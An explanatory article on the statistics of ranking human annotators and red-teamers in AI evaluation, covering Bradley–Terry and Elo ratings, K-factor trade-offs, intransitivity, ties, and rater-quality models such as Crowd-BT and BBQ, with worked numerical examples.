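# Reliability of human rater and red-teamer rankings in AI evaluation

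## How people are ranked in AI evaluation

Annotators (or raters) judge what AI systems produce, most often by reading two answers and choosing the better one. Red-teamers try to make an AI system do something harmful or forbidden, so that its developer can find the weakness and fix it. AI companies and researchers depend on both groups, whose members vary a great deal in care and skill. Developers therefore score the people as well as the models, and use the scores to decide whom to hire, how much to pay, whose votes to count for more, and whom to let go. Much of the math behind these scores comes from sports, especially chess.

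### The work, and what hangs on the ratings

A typical annotation job is a forced choice. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), sixteen annotators compared pairs of AI-written research reports with every clue to their source removed. They had to pick one report from each pair and explain why in a sentence or so. At least three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers expected each pair to take ten to fifteen minutes and flagged any judgment made in under three. Developers commonly use choices like these to train a preference model, which scores individual outputs, and then train the AI system to earn high scores, so an annotator's carelessness can affect the system's behavior.

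Commercial annotation is much bigger and harder to monitor. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) described contractors who rate and critique ChatGPT's answers on OpenAI projects that can include more than ten thousand people. Some only review other contractors' work. One contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one, and doubted that this made much difference when hundreds of other people were also rating.

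Red-teamers work in conversation with the system they attack. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had 324 crowdworkers talk an AI assistant into bad behaviour and pick the more harmful of two replies at each turn, so the same person attacked and judged. Public contests now collect such attacks on a larger scale. Gray Swan (2025), an AI security company, ran a month-long challenge with the UK AI Security Institute in which participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times. NIST, the US standards institute, argues for using people because real attackers keep looking for new methods and adapt them to the target, and a contest brings in people who do the same.

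A high rank in such a contest can bring work and money. The top ten in Gray Swan's challenge won fast-tracked job interviews at the company and at the UK institute, and 161 people shared 171,800 dollars in prizes. When Gray Swan announced *Proving Ground*, a series of weekly challenges, in June 2025, it said it had hired more than ten contractors directly from its contests (Gray Swan, 2025). Each successful attack in the series earns ten points towards a global leaderboard, and the company promotes the resulting profile as a record to show employers. Prize money has since grown to 300,000 dollars, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

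However, the order at the top of a ranking can depend on very little. The five leading red-teamers in the 2025 challenge each had exactly 924 unique breaks (successful attacks on distinct targets), which suggests they had run out of targets. Gray Swan ranked them by speed and paid $2,000 for first place and $1,000 for fifth.

For annotators, pay or continued work is more often at stake. On some crowdwork platforms, workers are paid for a task only if the client rates their work positively, according to SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that studies multinational companies. At Elon Musk's xAI, annotators had to take skills tests shortly before the company cut about 500 jobs. The Decoder's *xAI cuts 500 jobs* reported that the tests were meant to determine their future roles, but no public evidence shows that the scores decided who lost their jobs.

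Researchers often have to decide whether to keep a rater who seems unreliable. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged 120 pairs of answers. One of them agreed with the other five 49% of the time, while those five agreed with each other 56% of the time, and the researchers excluded that person. With 120 pairs, chance alone moves the agreement rate between any two people by four or five percentage points, so a gap of seven is a weak reason to drop someone. A less drastic option is to keep everyone and give less weight to the people who seem unreliable.

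### What meets what

All these scores start from comparisons, but the comparisons are of different things.

One way to rate annotators is by how well their choices fit a shared ranking. Annotators choose between pairs of AI outputs and are not compared directly with one another. The researcher combines everyone's choices into a ranking of the outputs, then measures how closely each annotator's choices follow it. A simpler version needs no ranking. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compares each annotator's choice with the majority choice of the other annotators on the same task. Leaving out the annotator's own vote matters because including it would inflate their agreement with the majority. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026) develops a fuller version, which estimates the ranking of outputs and the quality of each rater in one calculation.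 Neither version uses an answer key, so an annotator scores highly by agreeing with the pool.

Red-teamers compete directly against models, and each attack either succeeds or fails. Most organisers rank them by counting successes. In the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, designed by the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, participants rotate through all the models in 25-minute sessions, and two of three randomly assigned judges must approve each submission. A plain count is fairly even-handed there because everyone faces every model. It is much less so in an open contest where people choose their targets, so LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena* treats each round as a game between a player and a particular model and prompt, and rates players, models and prompts together. Someone still has to decide whether each attack worked, so judges' errors affect the ranking of red-teamers.

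The remaining method compares one person's work directly with another's. In *Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence* (Berijanian, Dork and colleagues, 2024), each of the researchers listed the causes and effects in twenty short passages from research on social and ecological problems. Language models produced lists too. The researchers then compared the lists for each passage in pairs, picking the better one or a tie, and nobody rated their own. This is the nearest thing to a chess tournament among annotators, but the study ranked only the lists within each passage. Ranking the people would require combining each person's results across passages, which was not necessary for the study's purpose of testing automatic measures of similarity.

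The same person can do well on one of these scores and badly on another. For example, someone who writes excellent annotations may have unusual taste when judging other people's.

### The Bradley–Terry and Elo formulas

Suppose the comparisons are in. The obvious score is a win rate, and its trouble is that it depends on the opposition. Winning eight contests in ten against feeble opponents may take less skill than winning five in ten against strong ones. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, deals with this by giving every contestant a positive number λ, its strength, and setting the chance that *i* beats *j* at

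$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j}$$

A contestant of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 three times in four. A contestant of strength 300 beats one of strength 100 just as often, because only the ratio of the strengths matters (or the difference, if they are expressed as logarithms). The usual method is to choose the strengths that make all the recorded results most probable. This also allows comparisons between contestants who have never met. If A beats B three times in four, and B beats C three times in four, then strengths of 9, 3 and 1 fit the results perfectly, and A should beat C nine times in ten.

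The Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, keeps a running score instead. Before a contest between A and B, with ratings *R*, the expected score of A is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

and after the contest A's rating becomes

$$R'_A = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

where *S* is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and one half for a draw. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. The K-factor, *K*, sets how far one result can move a rating. Chess federations often use 32 for new players and 16 for established ones, as Berijanian and colleagues note, and they took 32 for their own tournaments.

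When a player rated 1700 faces one rated 1500, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5, and 10 to that power is about 0.316, so the favourite's expected score is 1/1.316, or 76%. If the favourite loses, their rating changes by 32 × (0 − 0.76), a drop of about 24 points to 1676, and the underdog's rises to 1524. If the favourite wins, they gain 32 × (1 − 0.76), or just under 8 points. A 1700 player who wins 76% of such games gains 8 points about three times for every loss of 24, so their rating stays roughly the same. If they win more or less often than that, their rating drifts until their expected score matches their actual win rate.

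Elo ratings are Bradley–Terry strengths on another scale. Substituting λ = 10^(R/400) into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the Elo expected score. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so a 400-point favourite should win ten times for each loss, or about 91% of the time, and an 800-point favourite should win a hundred times for each loss. The starting value is a convention and has no meaning on its own. Berijanian and colleagues started everyone at 1000, while *HAL* (2026), a paper on making language models sound more human, used 1500. Researchers often skip the running update, fit Bradley–Terry strengths to all the data at once, and publish the result in Elo points because readers know them. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) does this for 39 AI models that play games. Its top two models are 63 points apart, which gives the first odds of about 1.4 to one of beating the second.

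The running version's ratings depend on the order of games, a defect the all-at-once fit avoids. If A and B both start at 1500 and each wins one of two games, the winner of the second game finishes ahead. For example, if A wins first, A rises to 1516 and B falls to 1484. B's win then counts as a mild upset and moves 17.5 points, so B finishes ahead, 1501.5 to 1498.5. Berijanian and colleagues write that the order of games does not affect the final ranking, which is wrong for the formula they give. *HAL* works around the problem by averaging the ratings from 500 random orderings.

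### Reliability, agreement and validity

Either formula will produce a ranking from any set of results, even coin tosses. Whether a ranking of people means anything depends on its reliability and validity.

Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that would recur if someone repeated the measurement. In terms of variance (the square of the standard deviation),

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance of lasting differences}}{\text{variance of lasting differences} + \text{variance of error}}$$

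If a group's ratings have a standard deviation of 100 points and the error in one person's rating has a standard deviation of 50, then error accounts for 2,500 of the total variance of 10,000, and reliability is 0.75. In practice, evaluators can estimate reliability by randomly splitting each person's comparisons into two halves, scoring everyone on each half, and correlating the two sets of scores. This somewhat understates reliability because each score uses only half the data.

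Inter-rater agreement is about the material: how often do different people give the same verdict on the same item? Raw percentages flatter raters, because two people who toss coins agree half the time. Fleiss's kappa, a common measure for three or more raters, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - \bar P_e}{1 - \bar P_e}$$

Here *P̄* is the share of pairs of raters who agree, averaged over items, and *P̄ₑ* is the share expected if raters assigned the same overall mix of verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Suppose three reviewers judge whether each of four attacks succeeded. They are unanimous on two attacks (one yes, one no) and split two to one on the others, once each way. Only one of the three pairs agrees on a split item, so *P̄* is (1 + 1 + ⅓ + ⅓)/4, or 0.67. Half of all verdicts are yes, so *P̄ₑ* is 0.5² + 0.5², or 0.5. Kappa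 is therefore 0.33, well below the raw agreement of 0.67.

Real agreement figures are often not much better, and they depend on how finely the raters have to judge. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers re-rate a sample of attacks on a five-point scale of success. With the original attacker included as a fourth rater, kappa was 0.32. Collapsing the scale to yes or no raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker raised it to 0.55. Ties similarly lower agreement in pairwise judgements. Among the five annotators whom *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* kept, 63% of disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice, and annotators agreed well when both made a definite choice.

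High agreement among raters can be a sign that a ranking of them is unreliable. If equally careful raters agree on nearly everything, few lasting differences separate them, so their order is mostly noise. Adding one person who guesses lowers agreement but makes the ranking more reliable, because that person will come last every time.

Validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is used to stand for, and a score can be highly reliable without it. Ganguli and colleagues noticed that some crowdworkers produced attacks from a template, asking for an insulting term for some group that starts with some letter, then changing the group and the letter. Imagine three red-teamers, one of whom works like that:

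| Red-teamer | Successes, week 1 | Successes, week 2 | Distinct weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (template) | 60 | 58 | 1 |
| B | 21 | 23 | 14 |
| C | 9 | 8 | 6 |

Counting successes gives the order A, B, C in both weeks, and the scores hardly change. Whether the count is valid depends on what it is used for. It is badly wrong as a measure of who finds new weaknesses, because A should rank last, but it might be good enough for a company that only wants a large number of attacks to test a filter against.

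Annotators' scores can fail in the same way, but less visibly. People tend to prefer longer answers. If most of a pool has that habit, an annotator who always picks the longer answer will match the shared ranking well, while one who looks past length will seem unreliable. More votes from the same pool will not reveal the problem. *JudgmentBench* tested for this bias by regenerating the weaker output in a pair to reverse which was longer, then bringing annotators back to judge 300 such comparisons.

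## What Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings assume about people

A Bradley–Terry fit maximises the probability of all the recorded results. If *w(g)* won contest *g* and *l(g)* lost it, that probability is

$$P(\text{all results}) = \prod_{g} \frac{\lambda_{w(g)}}{\lambda_{w(g)} + \lambda_{l(g)}}$$

Most of the model's assumptions are visible in this line. Each person has a single λ for every kind of task. That λ does not change over time, so a red-teamer has the same strength in their first attack as in their five-hundredth. The line multiplies the probabilities of the results, which is correct only if the contests are independent, meaning that once you know the strengths, one result doesn't help you predict another. The model also assumes that no contest ends in a tie. Elo makes the same assumptions, except that it allows strength to change slowly.

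People violate all of these assumptions to some degree. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight large collections of results, six of them from games between people, such as chess, tennis and Scrabble. The model failed in all eight. However, the largest collection has almost 13 million games, enough to reveal even a trivial departure from the model, and the departures did little harm to predictions of the next result. In all six human games, the best predictor was Elo or a close relative, which beat systems that store several numbers per player or a separate record for each pair. Those systems need more data than most people generate (players averaged between 39 and 201 matches, depending on the game). Many annotators and red-teamers will have no more results than that, so a single number may be the best predictor available even though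 its assumptions are false.

Predicting well on average is a lower bar than putting particular people in the right order, however.

### Changing strength and the order of results

Suppose a player starts at 1500 and meets an opponent fixed at 1500 ten times, with K = 32, winning five and losing five.

| | Wins come first | Losses come first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1500 | 1500 |
| After 5 games | 1573 | 1427 |
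| After 10 games | 1485 | 1515 |

The first win adds 16 points to the player's starting rating of 1500. The fifth adds only 13, because by then the player is the favourite. The first loss then takes away 19, because a player rated 1573 was expected to win. The five wins add 73 points and the five losses take away 88, so the player ends at 1485. If the losses come first, the player ends at 1515. A Bradley–Terry fit gives 1500 in both cases, because its likelihood is a product over the games and is the same in any order.

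According to *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings differ because each Elo update is only one small step towards the Bradley–Terry fit, calculated from one result. A full fit goes over all the results repeatedly until the strengths stop changing. Elo uses each result only once, so the latest results have the most influence.

Elo counts recent results more heavily, which is a defect when rating a language model with fixed weights, since a win in March is as informative as a win in May. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update on a site where users vote between two anonymous models, describes how the site's operators handled this problem. They launched with Elo, found that the ratings were unstable, averaged the scores from 1,000 shuffles of the votes, and then switched to Bradley–Terry, reasoning that most models do not change.

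People's skills change. Five wins and five losses can occur in 252 different orders, and only one puts all the losses first, so a red-teamer with that record has probably improved. Their Bradley–Terry rating of 1500 is a fair average of their past performance but a poor estimate of their current skill. Their Elo rating of 1515 is closer, though still too low. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains that a score updated after each game adapts to change but never settles on the true value, while a score fitted to all games at once settles but does not adapt. The paper uses a running score for the players in RedTeam Arena. The same calculation rates the models there, which mostly don't change, so it would make sense to let the players' ratings move faster than the models'.

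This requires the data to be in the order in which the person did the work. If an evaluator runs Elo on a file sorted by task number, the "recent" results are just those from tasks with high numbers. Order can also mislead when a contest puts its easy targets first, because everyone will seem to get worse unless the targets' own ratings fully account for the difference in difficulty.

### What the K-factor trades away

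Halving K to 16 in the ten-game example shrinks the gap between the two orders from 30 points to 8, but it also makes the ratings respond more slowly to real change.

The trade-off is easy to approximate for someone who keeps meeting equal opponents with fixed ratings. Near equality, each rating point changes the expected score by about 0.00144 (the natural logarithm of 10, divided by 1,600). Each game therefore removes about 0.00144 × K of any error in the rating, or 4.6% when K is 32. But each game also pushes the rating up or down by about K/2 points, even if the person's strength is exactly what it was. Over many games the two effects balance:

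| K | Games needed to halve an error | Lasting random error (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60 | 26 points |
| 16 | 30 | 37 points |
| 32 | 15 | 53 points |
| 64 | 7 | 76 points |

The values in the last column do not shrink with experience. At K = 32, two equally good red-teamers with a thousand results each will often be 75 points apart, a gap that implies the higher-rated one would win 61% of the time. A bonus for first place on such a leaderboard therefore partly rewards recent luck.

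A low K makes ratings slow to reflect real changes in performance. At K = 8, a red-teamer who discovers a powerful new technique needs about 60 more contests before the rating shows half of the improvement, and an annotator who has become careless stays near the top for just as long. Chess federations compromise by using a lower K for established players. Glicko, a relative of Elo, tracks the uncertainty of each rating and adjusts the size of its updates accordingly. An evaluator with enough past data can also try several values of K and keep the one that best predicts each next result, which need not be the 32 used in chess.

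### One number and a cycle of three red-teamers

Giving each person a single score assumes that results are transitive, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. This condition has several strengths. If A beats B three times in four, and B beats C equally often, weak transitivity requires only that A beat C at least half the time. Strong transitivity, as defined in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), requires at least three times in four. Bradley–Terry requires exactly nine in ten, because the odds of A beating C must equal the odds of A beating B multiplied by the odds of B beating C. People can therefore have a consistent order and still violate the model.

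They can also have no order at all. Imagine three red-teamers who race in pairs to break the same target, which the organiser picks at random from three equally common kinds:

| Weakness of the target | Fastest | Second | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls for role-play | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
| Misses harmful requests in code or cipher | Ben | Chloe | Ana |
| Loses track in long conversations | Chloe | Ana | Ben |

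Ana is faster than Ben on two of the three kinds of target, so she wins two-thirds of their races. Ben beats Chloe just as often, and Chloe beats Ana just as often. If all the pairs meet equally often, each person wins half their races, and a Bradley–Terry fit rates all three at 1500. It predicts that both people in any race have a 50% chance of winning, although one of them wins two-thirds of the time. A manager who saw only the ratings would have no reason to send Ana to the role-play targets, or to worry about losing Chloe, the only one who is good at long conversations.

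An uneven schedule produces more misleading results than equal ratings. Suppose Ana beats Ben in two races out of three, Ben beats Chloe equally often, and Ana and Chloe never meet. Odds of two to one correspond to 120 points, so the fit places Ana 120 points above Ben and Ben 120 above Chloe. This makes Ana a four-to-one favourite over Chloe, although Chloe would actually win two races in three. Any of the three can come top, depending on which pair the organiser leaves out.

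*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that whenever the true odds fail to multiply as Bradley–Terry requires, at least two schedules lead to different final Elo ratings. This applies to mild violations as well as cycles, and more comparisons would not fix it. Tang, Wang and Jin show that Elo can put players in the wrong order under an uneven schedule even when strong transitivity holds. They also prove that if every pair is equally likely to meet, Bradley–Terry gives the same order as plain win rates. The formula can therefore improve the order only when the schedule is uneven, and then the order depends on assumptions that people violate.

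Most red-teaming contests pit people against models, so cycles of wins in them have at least four members. For example, Ana breaks model X, model X withstands Ben, Ben breaks model Y, and model Y withstands Ana. Organisers can rate people separately for each kind of target, but each rating is then based on fewer results.

When applied to annotators' choices, these models usually rate the answers rather than the annotators. An annotator might prefer one answer to a second because it is more accurate, the second to a third because it is clearer, and the third to the first because it is shorter. No ranking of the three answers fits all those choices, so at least one choice will count as a mistake, even though the annotator may have had a good reason for each. Annotators' own ability also has several dimensions, but someone who judges code well and medical advice badly will get a single middling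 rating.

### Results that are not independent

Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, explicitly assume that results are independent when they derive Elo from the Bradley–Terry likelihood. This is probably the easiest assumption for a red-teamer to violate. The crowdworkers who attacked from a template produced many results from a single idea. If the template works once, it will probably work again, and if the developer blocks it, all the variants may fail.

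A standard formula gives a sense of the damage. If *n* results all have correlation ρ with one another, they carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 50 attacks and a correlation of only 0.2, that is 50/10.8, or fewer than five. The rating may still be roughly right, but its margin of error should be more than three times as wide as the usual calculation gives.

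Annotators' choices can also be correlated. A tired annotator makes a run of poor choices, and one who dislikes a certain style marks it down in every pair where it appears. A partial remedy is to calculate the margin of error by resampling whole sessions or whole families of attacks instead of single results. Elo does not correct for this correlation, so fifty variants of one attack move the rating as if they were fifty separate pieces of evidence.

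### Ties

LMSYS's Bradley–Terry fit treats ties as Elo does, counting each as half a win for both sides. Szczecinski and Djebbi showed that this is as if every contest consisted of two hidden games, with a tie when each side wins one. Equally matched contestants should then tie half the time. If real ties are more or less common than that, a rating gap no longer gives the right chance of winning.

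There are two classic alternatives. Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, treats a tie as a difference too small for the judge to notice. Davidson's, from 1970, adds a tie term to the Bradley–Terry formula, with ν setting how common ties are:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j + \nu\sqrt{\lambda_i \lambda_j}}$$

The choice can matter a lot. Suppose a reviewer compares two annotators' work on 100 items, prefers the first annotator's ten times and the second's five times, and calls the other 85 ties.

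| Treatment of ties | Gap between the annotators |
|---|---|
| Half a win each | 17 points |
| Rao–Kupper | 65 points |
| Davidson, or dropping the ties | 120 points |

For a single pair, Davidson's model estimates the gap between the players only from the ratio of wins to losses. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) argues that ties are also relevant to that gap. This seems right for the two annotators above. If a careful reviewer cannot tell whose work is better in 85 of 100 comparisons, the two are probably close in skill.

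But a tie can also come from the task. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three sets of votes on language models in which 30–40% of the contests were draws. When they stopped updating ratings after draws, the ratings predicted outcomes (including draws) slightly better, by 0.5% to 3% on average depending on the rating system. Leaving out the same number of results at random made no difference. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the questions GPT-4.1 labeled easiest and 1.35 times as likely on those it labeled most objective, while the closeness of the two models' ratings hardly affected how often they drew.

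Ties could easily distort people's ratings too. When two red-teamers both fail against a nearly unbreakable model, their tie reveals very little about either of them. Counting it as half a win each pulls their ratings together, so the ratings of people assigned the hardest targets move towards the middle. Dropping such ties is safer, but ties on tasks that normally distinguish stronger people from weaker ones are worth keeping.

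Some judges also call ties more readily than others, which a single ν cannot capture. Ameli and colleagues found that one tie parameter was not enough even for language models, where the classic models' errors on ties exceeded 10%. They let the tie rate vary between pairs, which reduced the error about a hundredfold. However, they fitted their model to 1.37 million comparisons, and few evaluators will have nearly that many for their annotators.

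### Two studies of language models

The best-known tests of these formulas in AI evaluation rank models rather than people. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) simulated 1,000 contests between two models with a fixed chance of winning, shuffled the results up to 10,000 times, and recalculated the Elo ratings with K between 1 and 64. When the better model won at least 60% of the time, it reliably ranked first. When it won about half the time, a single ordering could easily put the wrong model first, especially with a high K. This fits the K-factor table, since a 51% win rate corresponds to a gap of just 7 points. Averaging over at least 100 shuffles made the ratings stable.

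Boubdir and colleagues then added a third model to test transitivity. In one simulation, A beat B 75% of the time and B beat C 51% of the time. With K = 1, averaged over 100 shuffles, C was wrongly ranked above B, at 1361 to 1343. With K = 16, the order was correct. The error at K = 1 was an effect of the schedule. B had lost heavily to A, C had never played A, and the ratings moved too slowly to make up for the difference. Boubdir and colleagues concluded that transitivity is not guaranteed in Elo ratings, but because A and C never met, the simulations cannot show whether A would have beaten C.

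In the 2023 version of their paper, Boubdir and colleagues checked their simulations against human judgements of Flan and Dolly, two families of small models that are now obsolete. In the version published at NeurIPS in 2024, they used Chatbot Arena votes instead, leaving out ties. Ratings calculated from a single ordering of the votes were volatile for two versions of GPT-4 with a 51–49 record, but stable for two versions of Claude with a 59–41 record.

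In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) compared Elo with Bradley–Terry, Glicko and a Markov chain method, which ranks models by simulating voters who move from model to model and favour winners. They used a large, uneven dataset from Chatbot Arena, with 57 models and between 954 and 30,416 contests per model, and a smaller one, SLAM, with 11 models and just over 500 contests each. They measured how often each method kept three models in order when the first had beaten the second and the second had beaten the third. They also measured how well each method predicted results it had not seen, using an F1 score, where 1 is perfect.

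| Method | Order kept, Arena | Order kept, SLAM | Prediction, Arena | Prediction, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 77% | 57% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68% | 53% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 57% | 53% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51% | 52% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Elo predicted best on the lopsided data, but Daynauth and colleagues advise against it because its results varied so much with K. They recommend Glicko for large, uneven datasets and Bradley–Terry for most others. They also dispute the earlier advice about shuffling, since some models' ranks were still unsettled after more than 1,000 shuffles. More shuffling may not settle those ranks, because it removes the effect of order but cannot separate models that are nearly equal. With about 500 contests each, chance alone gives a rating a standard error of around 15 points.

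The order effect also applies to people, because it comes from the arithmetic. The remedy, shuffling the results, works less well for people because it destroys the evidence that a red-teamer has improved. If people's skill was probably steady over the period, a Bradley–Terry fit is the better choice. Otherwise, an evaluator can run Elo once in date order and accept the random error, or fit Bradley–Terry to recent results only.

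The ranking of rating methods is a weak guide for rating people, because it comes from competitors with unchanging ability and at least 500 contests each. It is most useful as evidence for even scheduling. On the evenly scheduled SLAM data, every method's ranking had a correlation of at least 0.91 with a ranking by plain win rate, and the methods predicted about equally well. An organiser who gives everyone the same mix of targets or opponents therefore solves much of the problem before choosing a formula, though Ana, Ben and Chloe would still all be rated 1500.

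## Rating annotators by how well their choices fit a shared ranking

To score annotators without an answer key, an evaluator has to know which answers are better, and the main evidence for that is the annotators' own votes. If the evaluator knew the strengths of the answers, they could count how often each annotator picks the stronger one, and if they knew how careful each annotator was, they could weight the votes and fit the strengths. Joint estimation starts from a guess at one of these, calculates the other from it, and alternates until the estimates settle. Its inventors mostly wanted a better ranking of the answers, so each annotator's score, called the rater quality parameter, is a by-product that most of the published tests do not check.

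### Reversing a contrarian's votes or ignoring them

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced Crowd-BT, which adds one number per rater to the Bradley–Terry model. Rater *k* follows the Bradley–Terry probability with chance η and its reverse otherwise:

$$P(k \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j) = \eta_k\,\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j} + (1-\eta_k)\,\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j}$$

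When η = 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. When η = 0.5, the probability is one half regardless of the strengths, so the rater's votes have no effect on the ranking. When η = 0, the rater reverses the ranking, and the fit counts each of their votes for *i* as a vote for *j*. Someone who misread the instructions and always picked the worse answer is then as informative as a perfect rater. The same would be true of the contractor who told Cox about deliberately picking the worst answer, if they had done so every time.

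Aczel and colleagues replace the reversal with a coin toss. In their model, BBQ (Bayesian Bradley–Terry with rater quality), rater *r* makes a real judgement with chance *q* and guesses otherwise:

$$P(r \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j) = \frac{1-q_r}{2} + \frac{q_r\,\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j}$$

The two formulas are closer than they look. Substituting *q* = 2η − 1 turns one into the other, so BBQ is Crowd-BT with every η below 0.5 ruled out. The difference shows only for people who do worse than a coin:

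| Rater | η | *q* | Chance of picking a 90% favourite | Votes in Crowd-BT | Votes in BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always judges | 1 | 1 | 90% | Count fully | Count fully |
| Guesses one time in five | 0.9 | 0.8 | 82% | Count for less | Count for less |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | Ignored | Ignored |
| Always picks the opposite | 0 | 0 | 10% | Reversed | Ignored |

Reversal recovers information from consistent contrarians, but it is risky when each person has cast few votes. Take a rater who tosses a coin 33 times. About one in seven such people will agree with the ranking 13 times or fewer, which looks like mild contrariness, and Crowd-BT will partly reverse votes that contain no information at all. BBQ loses nothing by ignoring them. Unless an evaluator has reason to expect many people who misunderstood the task, BBQ's choice seems the safer one. (Both models score a legitimate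 minority taste as error.)

### Two rankings that fit equally well

In Crowd-BT, replacing every strength λ with 1/λ changes the sign of its logarithm and so reverses the whole ranking. If every η is also replaced with 1 − η, the two terms of the formula swap places and the probability of every vote stays the same. Any set of votes therefore has two equally good explanations. Either the raters are mostly sound and answer A is the best, or they are mostly contrarians and answer A is the worst. Collecting more votes cannot show which is right, because the new votes will fit both explanations too.

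Chen and colleagues add an imaginary item to the calculation, which beats every real item once and loses to it once. This keeps the estimated strengths finite when some items never lose to the rest. The added wins and losses have the same effect if the ranking is reversed, so they do not help to choose between the two explanations. That choice depends on the starting values. They recommend starting with η = 1 for every annotator, on the ground that most annotators are good, and fitting the strengths first. The calculation then usually ends at the ranking that agrees with the majority.

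Their simulation shows what happens when the majority is wrong. They gave 100 objects known scores and had 100 simulated raters judge 400 pairs, ten raters to a pair. They then measured the share of all pairs that each method put in the right order:

| Raters' average chance of a right answer | Plain Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, starting from η = 1 | Crowd-BT, starting from five known answers per rater |
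|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 33% | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| 17% | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

In the last two rows, Crowd-BT starting from η = 1 produced an excellent ranking in reverse order, since its score of 0.11 is almost exactly 1 − 0.90. The 50% row is more worrying because Crowd-BT's good ranking there depended on a very slight lean among the raters. Plain Bradley–Terry scored 0.54, so the raters in that sample leaned very slightly the right way. If they had leaned slightly the other way, Crowd-BT would presumably have scored about 0.15, and every rater's score would have been reversed as well.

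Five known answers per rater are a poor test of any one person, but 100 raters supply 500 answers in total. That is enough here because the calculation uses them only to determine whether the ranking is the right way up or reversed. An evaluator worried about confused raters can therefore get a lot of protection from a few questions whose answers are certain.

BBQ has no such mirror image, because it does not allow a rater to be less accurate than a coin flip. Its scores still depend on which ranking the majority holds. If 60 raters rank the answers one way, 40 rank them the opposite way, and everyone casts the same number of votes, the best fit adopts the ranking of the 60 and gives the 40 low scores. The same 40 people would score high if most raters shared their ranking.

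Dropping the Bradley–Terry formula does not remove the need for such an assumption. Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, look for the order that agrees with the most comparisons, and they let raters differ in almost any way. They prove that, under suitable sampling, the share of pairs in the wrong order shrinks to zero as the number of raters grows. But the proof requires every rater, not just most, to favour the truly better item of any pair more often than the worse one.

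Another way to fix the direction of the ranking is to include items with settled scores. *E³mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI models understand emotion in videos. Fifteen volunteers first rated a set of clips on numerical scales, and the researchers kept the scores of 383 clips fixed as anchors. When annotators later compared new clips in pairs, 30% of the comparisons were meant to pair a new clip with an anchor of similar score. The ranking cannot be reversed because the anchors are fixed. This method relies on sound judgment from the volunteers rather than the annotators, but the volunteers' work is at least easier to check.

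### How BBQ calculates a rater's quality

BBQ starts with provisional strengths and qualities. It then works out, for each vote, the chance that the vote was a real judgement and not a coin toss. If *y* is the Bradley–Terry chance of the vote that the rater actually cast, this chance is

$$\gamma = \frac{q\,y}{q\,y + (1-q)/2}$$

Suppose a rater's current *q* is 0.8 and the pair has a 90% favourite. A vote for the favourite could come from a judgement (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72) or a coin toss (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10), so its weight is 0.72/0.82, or 0.88. A vote against the favourite could also come from a judgement, because a 90% favourite loses one time in ten (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08), or from a toss (0.10), so its weight is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. If the favourite's chance is only 55%, the two weights are 0.81 and 0.78, so disagreeing about a close pair barely lowers a rater's rating.

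The next step updates the rater's quality, which is roughly the average weight of their *n* votes:

$$q \leftarrow \frac{\text{sum of weights} + \alpha - 1}{n + \alpha + \beta - 2}$$

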